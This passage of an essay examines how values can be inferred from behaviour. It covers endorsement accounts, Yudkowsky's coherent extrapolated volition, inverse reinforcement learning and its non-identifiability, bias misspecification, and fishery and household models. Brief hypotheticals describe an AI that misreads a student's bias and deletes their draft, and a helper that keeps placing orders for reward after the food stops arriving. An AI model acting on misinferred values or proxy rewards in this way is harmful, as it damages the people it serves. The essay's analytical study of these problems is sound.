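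The endorsement account can withstand this objection if it relies less on an inner chooser and more on what the actual person says and does about the conflict. An economist who treats both the brother's smoking and the customer's choice of cake as errors ignores a difference that the two people can report themselves, which is that only the brother condemns what he does. The drawback is that the account then doesn't cover many ordinary preferences, including most of what people buy for lunch.

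### The gap between intention and behaviour

Words, like actions, can misrepresent what someone values. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran's *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (2006) combined 47 experiments that had changed what people intended to do, and measured how much their behaviour changed as a result. Experiments matter because people who intend to exercise may also differ from others in health, money or free time, so a correlation could exaggerate the influence of intentions.

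Intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations on average, and behaviour by 0.36. If intentions and behaviour are both normally distributed, the typical person in the treated groups had a stronger intention than about 75% of people in the control groups, but did better than only about 64% of them in behaviour. Intentions had less effect when people lacked control over the behaviour or when circumstances encouraged habits, which describes smoking well.

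These figures show that persuading people to say they intend to change is much easier than getting them to change, even when they do form a new intention and aren't just being polite to the researcher. The figures don't mean that about half of people act on their intentions. An intention also isn't the same as a value, since someone can value fitness and never plan to run.

Surveys have a similar weakness, which economists call *hypothetical bias*. People tend to say they would pay more for something than they do when the money is real. In *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, James Murphy and colleagues (2005) combined 28 studies that compared the two. The median ratio of hypothetical to actual payments was 1.35. At that ratio, someone who says they would give £13.50 to protect a wetland gives £10. The mean was higher, at 2.60, because a few studies found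 very large gaps.

Both sums are evidence of what people value, and both depend on how the researcher asks. For a coffee mug, the £10 may be what it is really worth to the person, and the other £3.50 may be exaggeration. This is less clear for the wetland, since someone asked for a voluntary donation might give less in the hope that others will pay. They might also care about the wetland as much as they said but be short of money that week.

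This affects anyone who tries to improve on behavioural data by asking people directly, as designers do when they rank a social media feed by what users say they want to see. It also undermines the simplest endorsement account, that a person's values are whatever they say they are. The account needs to remove the influence of ignorance, flattery and passing moods, which means asking what people would say if they reflected better than they have so far.

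### Which reflection counts

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an ambitious version in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which describes what a very powerful AI should do. He begins with a man who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. The man picks box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would follow his choice without getting him what he wanted. Yudkowsky's AI would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". He calls this their *extrapolated volition*.

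The proposal is called *coherent* because the AI would act only where the extrapolated wishes of different people agree. Yudkowsky expected some predictions of what people would want to fail. Small differences in how someone learned and thought might lead them to very different conclusions, and a person's wishes might contradict each other however long they reflected. The extrapolated person might also differ so much from the present one that the present person couldn't understand or accept the result. In such cases he wanted the AI to hold back.

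Each condition suggests that the brothers would want to quit. If they knew more, they would know what smoking does to lungs, and both already wish to be people who don't smoke. This last condition, being more the person one wishes to be, is close to Frankfurt's second-order volitions. It would leave the willing addict an addict, because he wishes to be exactly as he is, and only new knowledge could change his mind.

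This kind of prediction requires knowing the reasons for someone's present choices, not just the choices themselves. Sotala illustrates this with property law. American law traditionally held that a landowner also owned everything above the land, to an indefinite height. Aeroplanes then raised the question of whether every flight was a trespass. Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld this. Sotala suggests that the change seemed right because it did landowners little harm and made a new kind of travel possible. An AI that knew only that people preferred ownership to extend indefinitely upward could not have predicted that the change would seem right to them.

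Even with the reasons, someone has to choose the conditions for reflection. Lewis asks for vivid imagination, Watson for a cool moment, and Yudkowsky for more knowledge and faster thought. These conditions can lead to different conclusions. A smoker who learns the statistics on lung disease may become more determined to stop, while another who vividly imagines his last cigarette with an old friend may decide to keep one a month. The order of the arguments and who presents them could also matter. Choosing conditions because they lead to the right values would be circular, since the conditions were supposed to identify those values.

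The commenter who brought up religious tolerance in the LessWrong exchange would add living with other people to these conditions. Yudkowsky's formula already partly includes this, because one of its conditions is that people "had grown up farther together".

Yudkowsky also wants people's volition to be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", which creates a problem when someone objects to part of the process. A zealot who thinks heresy is contagious would refuse to have his views developed in the company of heretics. If the designers of the process respect his refusal, his extrapolated views may never become tolerant. If they don't, they have overruled him about how he should reflect, and his own endorsement no longer settles what he values.

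Living together doesn't always improve people, either. Children who grow up among smokers often take up smoking, and people who live under a tyrant may learn to admire obedience. One possible test is whether people still approve of a value once they know how they came to hold it. Someone who traces their tolerance to a long and exhausting war may still approve of it, while someone who learns that they admire obedience because they were afraid as a child may not. This test seems better than trusting either the original view or the final one, but the willing addict would pass it too, because he could know exactly how the drug made him love it and approve of every step.

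## Whether behaviour can single out one set of values

Other people can learn of the willing addict's approval only through what he does, including what he says. But machine-learning researchers have proved that even a record of what someone would do and say in every possible situation doesn't settle what that person values. An observer also needs to know, or assume, how the person gets from values to actions.

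### From behaviour back to rewards

In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which scores each action in each state, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. This works well for chess, where a win can count as 1 and a loss as −1, but a reward function for tidying a table is much harder to write. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with the behaviour of someone who already does the task and looks for a reward function on which that behaviour scores highly.

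A *policy* is a rule that gives an agent's action in every state. A *planner* is whatever turns the agent's reward function into its policy, including the agent's biases and errors. A perfect planner produces the policy with the highest expected total reward. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume a perfect or nearly perfect planner, estimate the policy from observed behaviour, and solve for the reward function.

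According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. Economists have developed similar methods separately. One study estimated Danish car buyers' preferences and used them to simulate the effect of lower taxes on new cars. Past purchases couldn't show this effect directly because the tax had hardly ever changed.

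In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), the paper that formally introduced the problem, Ng and Russell pointed out that many reward functions fit any given behaviour. The simplest gives zero reward for everything, so every policy earns the same total and whatever the agent does is optimal. Any other reward function also fits if the agent couldn't expect to earn more under it by acting differently in any state.

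A common way to get more out of the data is to assume that people choose better options more often, but not always. In the *noisy-choice model*, the probability of a choice is proportional to

exp(β × expected utility)

where β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they make fewer and fewer mistakes. Suppose salad is worth 1 more than soup to someone with a β of 1. The odds of salad are then e¹ to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, so they choose it on about 73% of days. A reward of zero for everything would predict an even split, so these choices rule it out. They also show how strong the preference is, but only in combination with β, because a difference of 0.5 and a β of 2 would give the same 73%.

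The soup days could be mistakes. Or, as in the economists' version, the person could be choosing the best option every day for reasons the observer can't always see, such as a sore throat. Rawat and Rust explain that both approaches lead to essentially the same formula. Someone who wanted to help would need to know which was right, because they should prevent mistakes but not interfere when the person wants soup for a sore throat.

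The formula doesn't account for people who repeatedly make the same mistake, as the brother who never quits smoking may do. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) point out in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* that a model may predict such a smoker's behaviour very well and still get his values wrong.

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Suppose Noor chooses salad when she orders lunch at nine in the morning, but takes chips when she chooses in the queue at one o'clock. If a colleague asks later what she wishes she had eaten, she says salad. Most people would conclude that she prefers salad on the whole and gives in to temptation.

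*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how much this conclusion assumes. The paper supposes that the observer already knows the person's whole policy, so further watching would add nothing. The observer then has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function. A pair fits if the planner produces the policy when given that reward function.

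They prove in one line that any reward function can fit the observed policy. The proof pairs the function with a planner that produces that policy whatever reward function it receives. For example, Noor's real goal might be to eat the canteen trays, and her planner might be so bad that this goal leads her to order salad at nine and take chips at one.

Armstrong and Mindermann also describe three *degenerate* pairs that an observer can construct directly from the policy. The table lists these pairs for Noor, along with the explanation most people would give and its mirror image.

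| Planner | Reward function | What a helper who believed this would do |
|---|---|---|
| Plans well in advance but gives in to temptation | Salad is better than chips | Get her to order in the morning |
| Indifferent: produces her actual behaviour whatever the rewards | Zero for everything | Anything, since nothing matters to her |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Leave everything as it is |
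| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Stop her from doing whatever she was about to do |
| The tempted planner, but with the sign of every reward reversed first | Chips are better than salad | Keep her away from salad |

All five explanations predict the same lunches and the same remarks to her colleague. The last planner behaves as the tempted planner would if every reward had the opposite sign. The rewards in that row are already reversed, so the two reversals cancel out.

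An AI that wanted to help could try to limit the damage from choosing the wrong row. Its *regret* is how much less its policy earns than the best policy would under the true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017) that, whatever policy the AI follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

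For a single lunch with two dishes and rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2, which occurs when the AI picks a dish worth −1 and the other is worth 1. An AI that always picks salad risks a regret of 2. If it tosses a coin when one dish is worth −1 and the other 1, it earns 0 on average, so its average regret is 1, exactly half the maximum. No other policy can guarantee a lower average regret.

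This bound covers the worst case, which may involve a reward function that nobody has. An AI could do far better on average if it knew which reward functions were likely, but the policy doesn't contain that information.

### Why simplicity doesn't choose between them

Most of these explanations seem ridiculous, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest that fits wouldn't lead an observer to the sensible one. They measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out.

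The argument begins by showing that no fitting pair can be much shorter than the policy itself, because one short instruction, to apply the planner to the reward function, recovers the policy from the pair. Turning the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs also takes only a few lines of code, so these are about as short as a fitting pair can be. If the policy takes a million bits and each conversion, in either direction, takes 100, every fitting pair needs at least 999,900 bits and the degenerate ones need at most 1,000,100.

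The mirror image of the sensible pair is also about as short as the sensible pair, because it adds only two minus signs. This small difference doesn't favour the sensible version, because a programmer could just as easily describe people as minimising a quantity, and then the mirror image might be shorter. Simplicity alone gives no good reason to think that Noor prefers salad to chips and not the reverse.

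Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible pair is much longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify which of someone's habits are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. In one experiment, for example, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account of this bias would have to explain why it seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, within and across cultures, about what counts as irrational, and nobody has found a simple procedure for settling these disagreements.

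If the sensible pair took 50 more bits to describe than a degenerate one, a prior that halves the probability with every extra bit would make the sensible pair about a quadrillion times less likely. More observations wouldn't change this, since both pairs predict the same behaviour.

### How secure the simplicity argument is

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible pair, making its program as short as possible. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by calling a language reasonable only if the conversions between pairs are short in it, though they leave "short" to intuition. Under this definition, they prove that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum length and that the mirror image is about as long as the original. They only conjecture that the sensible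 pair is longer than the degenerate ones.

That conjecture seems to be the weakest part of the argument. If Noor's brain contains something like goals and a fallible way of pursuing them, the sensible pair may be the shortest way to generate her behaviour, even if it is extremely complicated. Describing her temptation might then add very little length, because any short program that sends her to the chips at one o'clock might already contain that description.

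The argument may also prove too much, because a similar one could be made about physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by laws and starting conditions. A degenerate theory could have no starting conditions and only one law, that the actual history happens. Given the history, this theory is also easy to write down, yet physicists have done well by preferring simple theories. But physicists can test much of what they want to know through predictions. Noor's helper needs to know more than what she will do, because it should serve her reward function and correct her planner. The objection from physics also doesn't solve the mirror-image problem.

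Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. If running time counts too, the indifferent planner still does well because it takes hardly any longer to run than the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but an observer could then combine those pairs, for instance by treating Noor as indifferent in the morning and greedy in the afternoon.

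### Watching in more places

More observation resolves some ambiguities. If Noor always takes soup to the window table, she may like the view or want to be near the soup counter. If the canteen moves the counter, where she sits next will probably show which. Amin and Singh (2016), whose work Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, showed that someone who observes an optimal agent in enough environments can work out its reward function, except for its zero point and scale.

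This works because the observer already knows that the agent plans perfectly. If the planner is unknown, moving the soup doesn't help, because an indifferent planner can include a rule for every position of the counter. Noor's complete policy already covers all these cases.

Most of this work also assumes that people know what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone still finding out, such as a film fan who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. One version assumes only that the learner's average regret shrinks towards zero over time. The observer can then learn which option is best, but is not guaranteed in general to learn how good the others are. For example, a new employee who values soup at 1 may end up eating it every day whether she values pasta at 0.9 or 0.1.

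To find the best option, the observer only has to assume that the learner's last choice was the best one. This assumption is close to the greedy pair in the table, and it works here because Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the learner eventually chooses well. If the learner follows the noisy-choice model with a known β, the observer can recover more, including the relative value of the options.

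Two other recent papers extend the problem. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that when several agents respond to each other, one fixed pair of policies can leave the reward function undetermined. In some cases the pair isn't even enough to find a reward function that reliably predicts how an agent would respond to other strategies. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines what an agent might do in new conditions when we are uncertain about both its rewards and its model of the world. As with the people with umbrellas, the agent's behaviour is then hard to interpret because it depends on both beliefs and desires.

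### Assuming a particular bias

Another approach is to build known human errors into the planner. Evans and colleagues did this for false beliefs and present bias. In their example, an agent looking for lunch values a vegetarian café more overall but finds doughnuts tempting up close. A *naive* agent doesn't foresee the temptation, so it takes the shortest route to the café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. A *sophisticated* agent foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

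An agent that simply preferred doughnuts would have gone to another branch, slightly closer to where it started. The detour is therefore evidence about the agent's values that the meal alone doesn't provide. Evans and colleagues' program calculates how likely the observed route would be under many combinations of values, beliefs, biases and noise.

In a case where the agent ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, the program gave a probability of 0.59, only a little better than even, that the agent preferred the café. That probability rises if the program starts with a lower estimate of how often the agent makes random mistakes. A model without present bias inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts.

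Evans and colleagues also showed 120 people two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café, then asked them to explain the naive and sophisticated routes. Participants gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to or avoiding temptation. This is good evidence that the program's inferences from such behaviour resemble people's, but it doesn't show that people's inferences are correct, since the diners were imaginary.

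A known bias can even make someone's preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards next to a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their behaviour doesn't show which they prefer. An overly optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows their preference.

But the observer has to assume the right bias. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) imagine a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work. An AI that assumed present bias might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

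### Learning the bias from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner without choosing a bias in advance. This is impossible without any assumptions, so they assumed that a person plans the same way in similar situations. They also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows what the person wants in some tasks.

Shah and colleagues tested this on simulated agents in small mazes, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. The six kinds of agent included optimal, short-sighted and overconfident ones, and each had a second version with random noise. A neural network stood in for the planner. They then measured how much of the available reward someone could collect by planning perfectly with the inferred reward function.

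| Method | Average over all 12 agents | Optimal agent | Agent whose only flaw is noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume an optimal agent | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Assume noisy choice | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
| Learn the planner and rewards together, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
| Learn them together without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
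| Assume an optimal agent, with an exact planner in place of the network | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% |

Learning the planner did better on average than assuming the wrong one. Shah and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the neural network's inaccuracy outweighed this benefit, because for the optimal agent they reported 98.1% with the exact planner and only about 86–87% with learned ones. In their full results, however, the exact planner averaged well below both successful learning methods because it did very badly when the agent was noisy.

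Without the near-optimal start, the network learned almost nothing useful about what the agents wanted (the 2.6% row). Yet when Shah and colleagues moved the walls and had each method predict the optimal agent's moves, this version was right 72.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% for the version that started near optimal. The method that was best at predicting behaviour was therefore among the worst at finding the values behind it, which is the danger Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

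These were simple simulated agents, and real people probably have different biases in different tasks. The experiment still shows how important one assumption about competence was, since 8,000 examples of behaviour were not enough to single out the agents' values without it.

### Assuming that people use limited thought well

*Resource rationality* is the idea that people make good use of the time, memory and attention they have. If so, many apparent biases may be sensible shortcuts. Suppose reading a long menu would take Noor 2 units of effort, and she expects to find a dish only 1.5 units better than the soup at the top. She should order the soup without reading on.

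This gives an observer something more specific to look for than "some planner or other". *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) discusses methods that assume an agent has limited attention and estimate both what it values and how much effort it takes to get information. An observer could test this idea on Noor by giving her a shorter menu. If she then stops ordering soup, she probably chose it to save effort.

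Armstrong and Mindermann accept that resource rationality could in theory explain many biases and suggest which planners are likely, but they think doing this would be extremely difficult in practice. People's shortcuts may suit the environments in which their ancestors evolved rather than a modern canteen. An observer who explained the shortcuts this way would have to assume that human goals are roughly those of evolution, which they aren't.

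Deciding what to count as a burden is also a problem. Noor may find reading menus tedious, in which case a helper should read them for her. Or she may enjoy not having to think about lunch, in which case a helper who keeps suggesting better dishes would spoil it. She could order the same dishes from every menu in either case.

### Looking at how someone decides

An observer could also study the process that leads to a decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice and Bob are playing poker. Only one very unlikely pair of cards could beat Alice's hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice matches his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and have judged from his manner that he will. The two reward functions that could explain her choice are exact opposites in this situation.

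If Alice were a program, someone could read her code. A step that calculates odds from the cards would suggest that she wants money, and a step that estimates Bob's confidence would suggest that she wants to flatter him. But the reader would still have to know that each step does what its name suggests, and the steps in a brain have no names.

This somewhat supports the desire account, which allows evidence about how a decision is made. On the steering account, such evidence makes no difference if the two versions of Alice would behave identically in every situation, as Wei Dai's robot and the original would.

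### Harmless and harmful errors

An observer doesn't always need to find the exact reward function. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show that even unlimited data often fits several reward functions, a problem called *partial identifiability*. They also consider how much this matters for a particular use, since the ambiguity is harmless if every function that fits the data leads to the same decision.

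The canteen manager only wants to know how many salads to make, so he or she could use any row of the table about Noor. Someone choosing lunch for Noor needs to know which dish she prefers, but not how strongly on an absolute scale. If two people want the last salad, the scale matters too, and their separate choices don't show who wants it more.

A harmless ambiguity can also become harmful when circumstances change. Suppose one reward function gives Noor 1 only for ordering salad, and another gives her 1 only for eating it. As long as every order arrives, the same choices are best under both. But if Noor cares about eating the salad and the canteen starts losing orders, a helper using the first function will keep placing them, because each order earns the full reward whether or not the salad arrives.

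Researchers call errors in the assumed planner *misspecification*. If an observer of a single repeated choice uses the wrong β, the inferred differences between dishes are too large or too small, but the order of the dishes stays the same. Other errors are more serious, and Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild misspecification can produce very large errors in the inferred reward function.

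A small mistake about someone's discount rate can lead to a large mistake about what they value. Suppose each step of delay reduces a reward to 90% of its value for a person. A reward of 10 that is 20 steps away is then worth about 1.2 to them now. If an observer learns the 1.2 figure from the person's choices but assumes a rate of 95%, the observer will infer that the person values the reward at only about 3.4 once it arrives, a third of its true value to them.

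In a longer study, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) set out exactly which departures from three standard planners are safe. They doubt that anyone will ever completely remove misspecification, except perhaps in very narrow settings. But they cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which better models of human behaviour reduced the error in the inferred rewards. So it is worth improving these models, even if nobody can yet say in general how accurate they need to be.

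### What an observer has to assume

People interpret each other all the time, and their interpretations often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share assumptions they didn't get from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake.

The most basic assumption is that people are better at getting what they value than at avoiding it. This rules out the version of Noor who loves chips but systematically plans as if she loved salad. An observer also has to assume that people plan in similar ways in similar situations. Otherwise, the observer could explain away every inconvenient choice by proposing a new bias. It also helps to know what someone wants in a few cases. If a plainly thirsty person walks past a drinking fountain, an observer can learn something about how they overlook things and use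 it to interpret less obvious choices.

These assumptions are modest, but none of them follows from a record of behaviour alone. They also don't settle some hard cases. Noor may be a salad lover with weak self-control, or someone who likes both planning healthy lunches and eating chips. To choose between these descriptions, an observer has to decide whether her morning order or her choice in the queue better represents her.

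The steering account can avoid this decision by treating whatever she reliably brings about as what she values. This assumes that she makes no systematic mistakes, a much stronger assumption than the others. On the endorsement account, the observer could ask her. But her answer to her colleague is part of the policy that all five explanations already fit. If the observer takes it as evidence that she prefers salad, they assume that she knows what she prefers and isn't just trying to sound healthy.

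## Overfishing and what a group's results show about its members

The fishers who emptied their stretch of sea are harder to interpret than Noor, who decides for herself what to order for lunch. Each fisher decided only how much to fish, and the number of fish left depended on all of their decisions together. So even an observer who knew that every fisher was perfectly rational couldn't infer their values from the result.

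### Why open fisheries earn so little

Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, argued that most of what people call overexploitation happens because the sea yields no *rent*, meaning income beyond the cost of using it. A farmer with good land can keep other people off it and keep the extra income, but a good fishing ground open to everyone attracts more boats until the catch is worth only what it costs to land. Karpoff (2021), in *The Tragedy of ‘The Tragedy of the Commons’*, quotes Gordon's conclusion that this is why fishers aren't wealthy, although the sea's resources are the richest available.

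The biologist Garrett Hardin made the problem famous in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), using the example of a pasture open to everyone. Each herder keeps the whole gain from an extra animal but bears only part of the damage to the grass, so they all keep adding animals. Hardin wrote that “Ruin is the destination toward which all men rush”, which, read literally, is close to the steering account because it names a state that everyone's actions tend toward. But he thought the herders were locked into a system that produced ruin, not that they valued it.

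Karpoff argues that Hardin wrongly blamed freedom and population growth in a limited world, and that Gordon had correctly blamed the lack of exclusive rights. Macmillan's *Common Resources and the Tragedy of the Commons* illustrates this with chickens, which people like to eat even more than tuna, but which are in no danger of extinction because somebody owns them. This makes it hard to infer people's values from results, because someone who enjoys both foods helps to bring about a world with more chickens and fewer tuna, even though their attitude to the two animals may be the same.

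In a later essay, Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin specified that an *unmanaged* commons ends in ruin, so his claim does not cover the many shared resources that have managers. Siegfried Ciriacy-Wantrup and Richard Bishop complained that economists had confused common property, which communities have long governed with rules, with resources open to anyone.

### Nine owners and one stretch of sea

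A small model with invented numbers shows how the problem arises. The sea holds at most 1,000 tonnes of fish, and each year the stock grows by

0.5 × stock × (1 − stock/1,000)

Each boat catches 1% of the stock a year and costs the value of 2 tonnes of fish to run. With E boats in total, the stock settles at 1,000 − 20E tonnes, where growth equals the catch. Each boat then catches 10 − 0.2E tonnes a year and makes a profit worth 8 − 0.2E tonnes.

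Nine owners each choose how many boats to run and stick to that number. They care only about their yearly profit once the stock has settled, which makes them more patient than many real fishers. If the other eight run 32 boats between them, the ninth faces these options:

| Boats the ninth owner runs | Boats in total | Stock (tonnes) | Ninth owner's profit (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 360 | 0 |
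| 3 | 35 | 300 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 36 | 280 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 37 | 260 | 3.0 |

The best choice is 4 boats, and the same is true for every other owner. These choices form a *Nash equilibrium*, which means that no owner can do better by changing only their own choice. The 36 boats catch 100.8 tonnes a year, and each owner earns 3.2.

With 20 boats, the stock would be 600 tonnes and the catch 120. If the owners divided the profit equally, each would get 8.9 tonnes. They would have more fish in the sea, more fish to sell and lower costs.

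The next table shows how the outcome depends on the number of owners. Fractions stand for boats that fish for part of the year.

| Who chooses the number of boats | Boats | Stock | Catch | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One owner of the whole sea | 20 | 600 | 120 | 80 |
| Two owners | 26.7 | 467 | 124.4 | 71.1 |
| Nine owners | 36 | 280 | 100.8 | 28.8 |
| Anyone who wants to fish | 40 | 200 | 80 | 0 |

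The last row is Gordon's open fishery, where new boats arrive until no profit is left. The second row is consistent with Karpoff's point that two competitors are enough to waste some of a fishery's value.

An owner who cuts back alone achieves very little. Suppose one of the nine gives up 2 of their 4 boats. If nobody else reacted, the stock would rise from 280 to 320 tonnes. But fishing now pays slightly better, so the others expand, and the stock ends up at about 284. The owner's profit falls from 3.2 to 1.7. Two American government biologists described the same problem in a 1919 report on Alaska's salmon canneries, which Karpoff quotes. They wrote that a canner's competitors would gladly can any fish he spared for spawning.

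### Owners who care about the fish

Perhaps the owners in the model overfish only because they care about nothing but profit. Suppose instead that each one also values the fish for their own sake, and would give up 1 tonne of profit a year to have 10 more tonnes of fish in the sea. Measured in tonnes of profit, what each owner now gets is

own profit + 0.1 × stock

In equilibrium each runs 3 boats instead of 4. The stock is 460 tonnes, and each owner gets 7.8 + 46 = 53.8. If they all stopped fishing, the stock would return to 1,000 tonnes and each would get 100. So nine people who would all rather close the fishery keep 27 boats at sea. They also leave fewer fish than the single owner in the table above, who values fish only as a source of income and leaves 600 tonnes.

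The difference between the two seas comes entirely from how much of the damage each person can prevent, though someone who compared them would probably conclude that the single owner cared more about fish. If one of the nine gives up a boat, that saves at most 20 tonnes of fish, which is worth 2 tonnes of profit to that person and 2 to each of the other eight.

### The depleted sea as a target

The test in the steering account is whether an outcome returns after a disturbance. In the original model, with 36 boats, the stock returns to 280 tonnes from any level above zero. If a disease cuts it to 100 tonnes, the fish grow by 45 tonnes a year while the boats take 36, so the stock recovers. If a charity restocks the sea to its full 1,000 tonnes, the boats take 360 tonnes in the first year, and the stock falls below 400 tonnes within five years.

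The boats and the sea together therefore form an optimizing system by Alex Flint's definition, and its target is a depleted sea. No owner wants the sea depleted, and all of them would be delighted if the charity's fish lasted.

A stricter test is whether an outcome comes back by another route when the usual one is blocked. Waste heat fails this test, but the depleted sea seems to pass it. Suppose the government halves the fishing season, so that each boat catches 0.5% of the stock but costs as much as before. If the owners kept their 36 boats, the stock would rise to 640 tonnes. But each boat would then earn more than it used to, so the owners would buy more boats until they had 54. The stock would settle at 460 tonnes, halfway back down to its old level, and each owner would earn 1.8, down from 3.2.

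The owners change their methods in response to the rule because they want to protect their income, but an observer could easily mistake this for a determined effort to keep the sea depleted. The stricter test still works if the observer applies it to each owner separately. An owner who is offered the same income from a fish farm will have no reason to go back to sea.

### An objective that nobody holds

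The fleet's behaviour also looks purposeful in a more exact sense. The owners' separate choices maximise the function

8E − 0.1 × (E² + the sum of each owner's boats squared)

At 36 boats, with 4 for each owner, the function's value is 288 − 0.1 × (1,296 + 144) = 144. At 20 boats, divided equally, it is about 115.6. The function is therefore higher at 36 boats than at 20, although every owner prefers 20. It is an *as-if objective*, a function that a system's behaviour maximises whether or not anyone holds it as a goal.

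The function works because it changes by exactly as much as an owner's profit whenever that owner alone changes their number of boats. If the other owners run 32 boats in total, going from 3 boats to 4 raises the owner's profit by 0.2, and the function also rises by 0.2. The extra boat costs each of the other eight owners 0.8, a total of 6.4, but the function leaves those losses out.

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley named such situations *potential games* in a 1996 paper. If people take turns improving their own positions, the function rises at every step until nobody can gain by moving alone. Potential games include many models of traffic congestion and competition between firms. Yildiz (2024) stresses in *Potential Games* that people can behave as though they shared one payoff function despite considerable conflict, and lists the prisoner's dilemma as an example. In that game, each of two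 suspects does better by informing on the other, but both are better off if neither informs than if both do.

Economists have long asked similar questions about markets. In *What Does an Oligopoly Maximize?*, Slade (1994) notes that a monopolist maximises profit, while a competitive industry of selfish firms behaves as if someone were maximising social welfare. Slade then derives the conditions under which a few large rivals behave as if one agent were maximising a “fictitious” objective.

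As the number of owners in the fishery grows, the function moves further from what any of them wants. With a single owner, the sum of squares is E², so the function becomes 8E − 0.2E², which is that owner's profit. With thousands of small owners, the sum of squares becomes negligible and the function is approximately 8E − 0.1E², which is highest at 40 boats, where nobody makes a profit.

Not every group has an as-if objective of this kind. Suppose two children each put down a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. The loser can always win by turning over their own coin, but that makes the other child the loser. If each loser does this in turn, the coins are back where they started after four turns. An objective that rose with every gain would then have to be higher than it was at the start, which is impossible because the coins are in the same position.

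The function predicts what the fleet does only when owners act one at a time, so its predictive success is weak grounds for calling it the fleet's values. If the nine owners could vote on the size of the fleet, they would unanimously choose 20 boats over 36, but the function implies the opposite. On Dennett's view, an agent's goals are the ones that best predict its behaviour. Here, the owners' desire to earn more, together with the rules under which they fish, best predicts what the fleet does.

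### Two consistent shoppers, one inconsistent household

A group can also seem to have no objective even when each of its members has one. Suppose Rosa and Leo share a kitchen and each have 12 to spend per week. Rosa wants 6 units of beans first and spends the rest on rice, while Leo wants 6 units of rice first and spends the rest on beans. In the first week, rice costs 1 per unit and beans cost 2, and in the second week the prices are swapped.

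| | Rosa (rice, beans) | Leo (rice, beans) | Household (rice, beans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | (0,6) | (6,3) | (6,9) |
| Second week | (3,6) | (6,0) | (9,6) |

Rosa and Leo each pass the tests of revealed preference, but their household fails them. It spends 24 each week, although the other week's basket would have cost only 21. Its baskets are three times those of the inconsistent shopper who bought (2,3) and then (3,2). An economist who saw only the household's receipts would conclude that the buyer was confused.

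In the 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that even if every person in an economy maximises a well-behaved utility function, the economy's total *excess demand* can follow almost any pattern. Excess demand is the amount of each good that people want to buy at given prices minus the amount they have to sell. The total must change smoothly with prices and depend only on relative prices, and the value of what people want to buy must equal the value of what they offer to sell. Provided there are at least as many people as goods, more or less any pattern that meets these conditions is possible. For example, people as a group may buy more of something when its price goes up.

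The theorem shows only what is possible, and real markets may be much better behaved, perhaps because of how income is distributed. Economists can also get more testable predictions if they know each person's income, but that is information about individuals. Without it, a group's purchases can look inconsistent even if each member chooses consistently, just as a fleet can appear to have a goal that none of its owners share.

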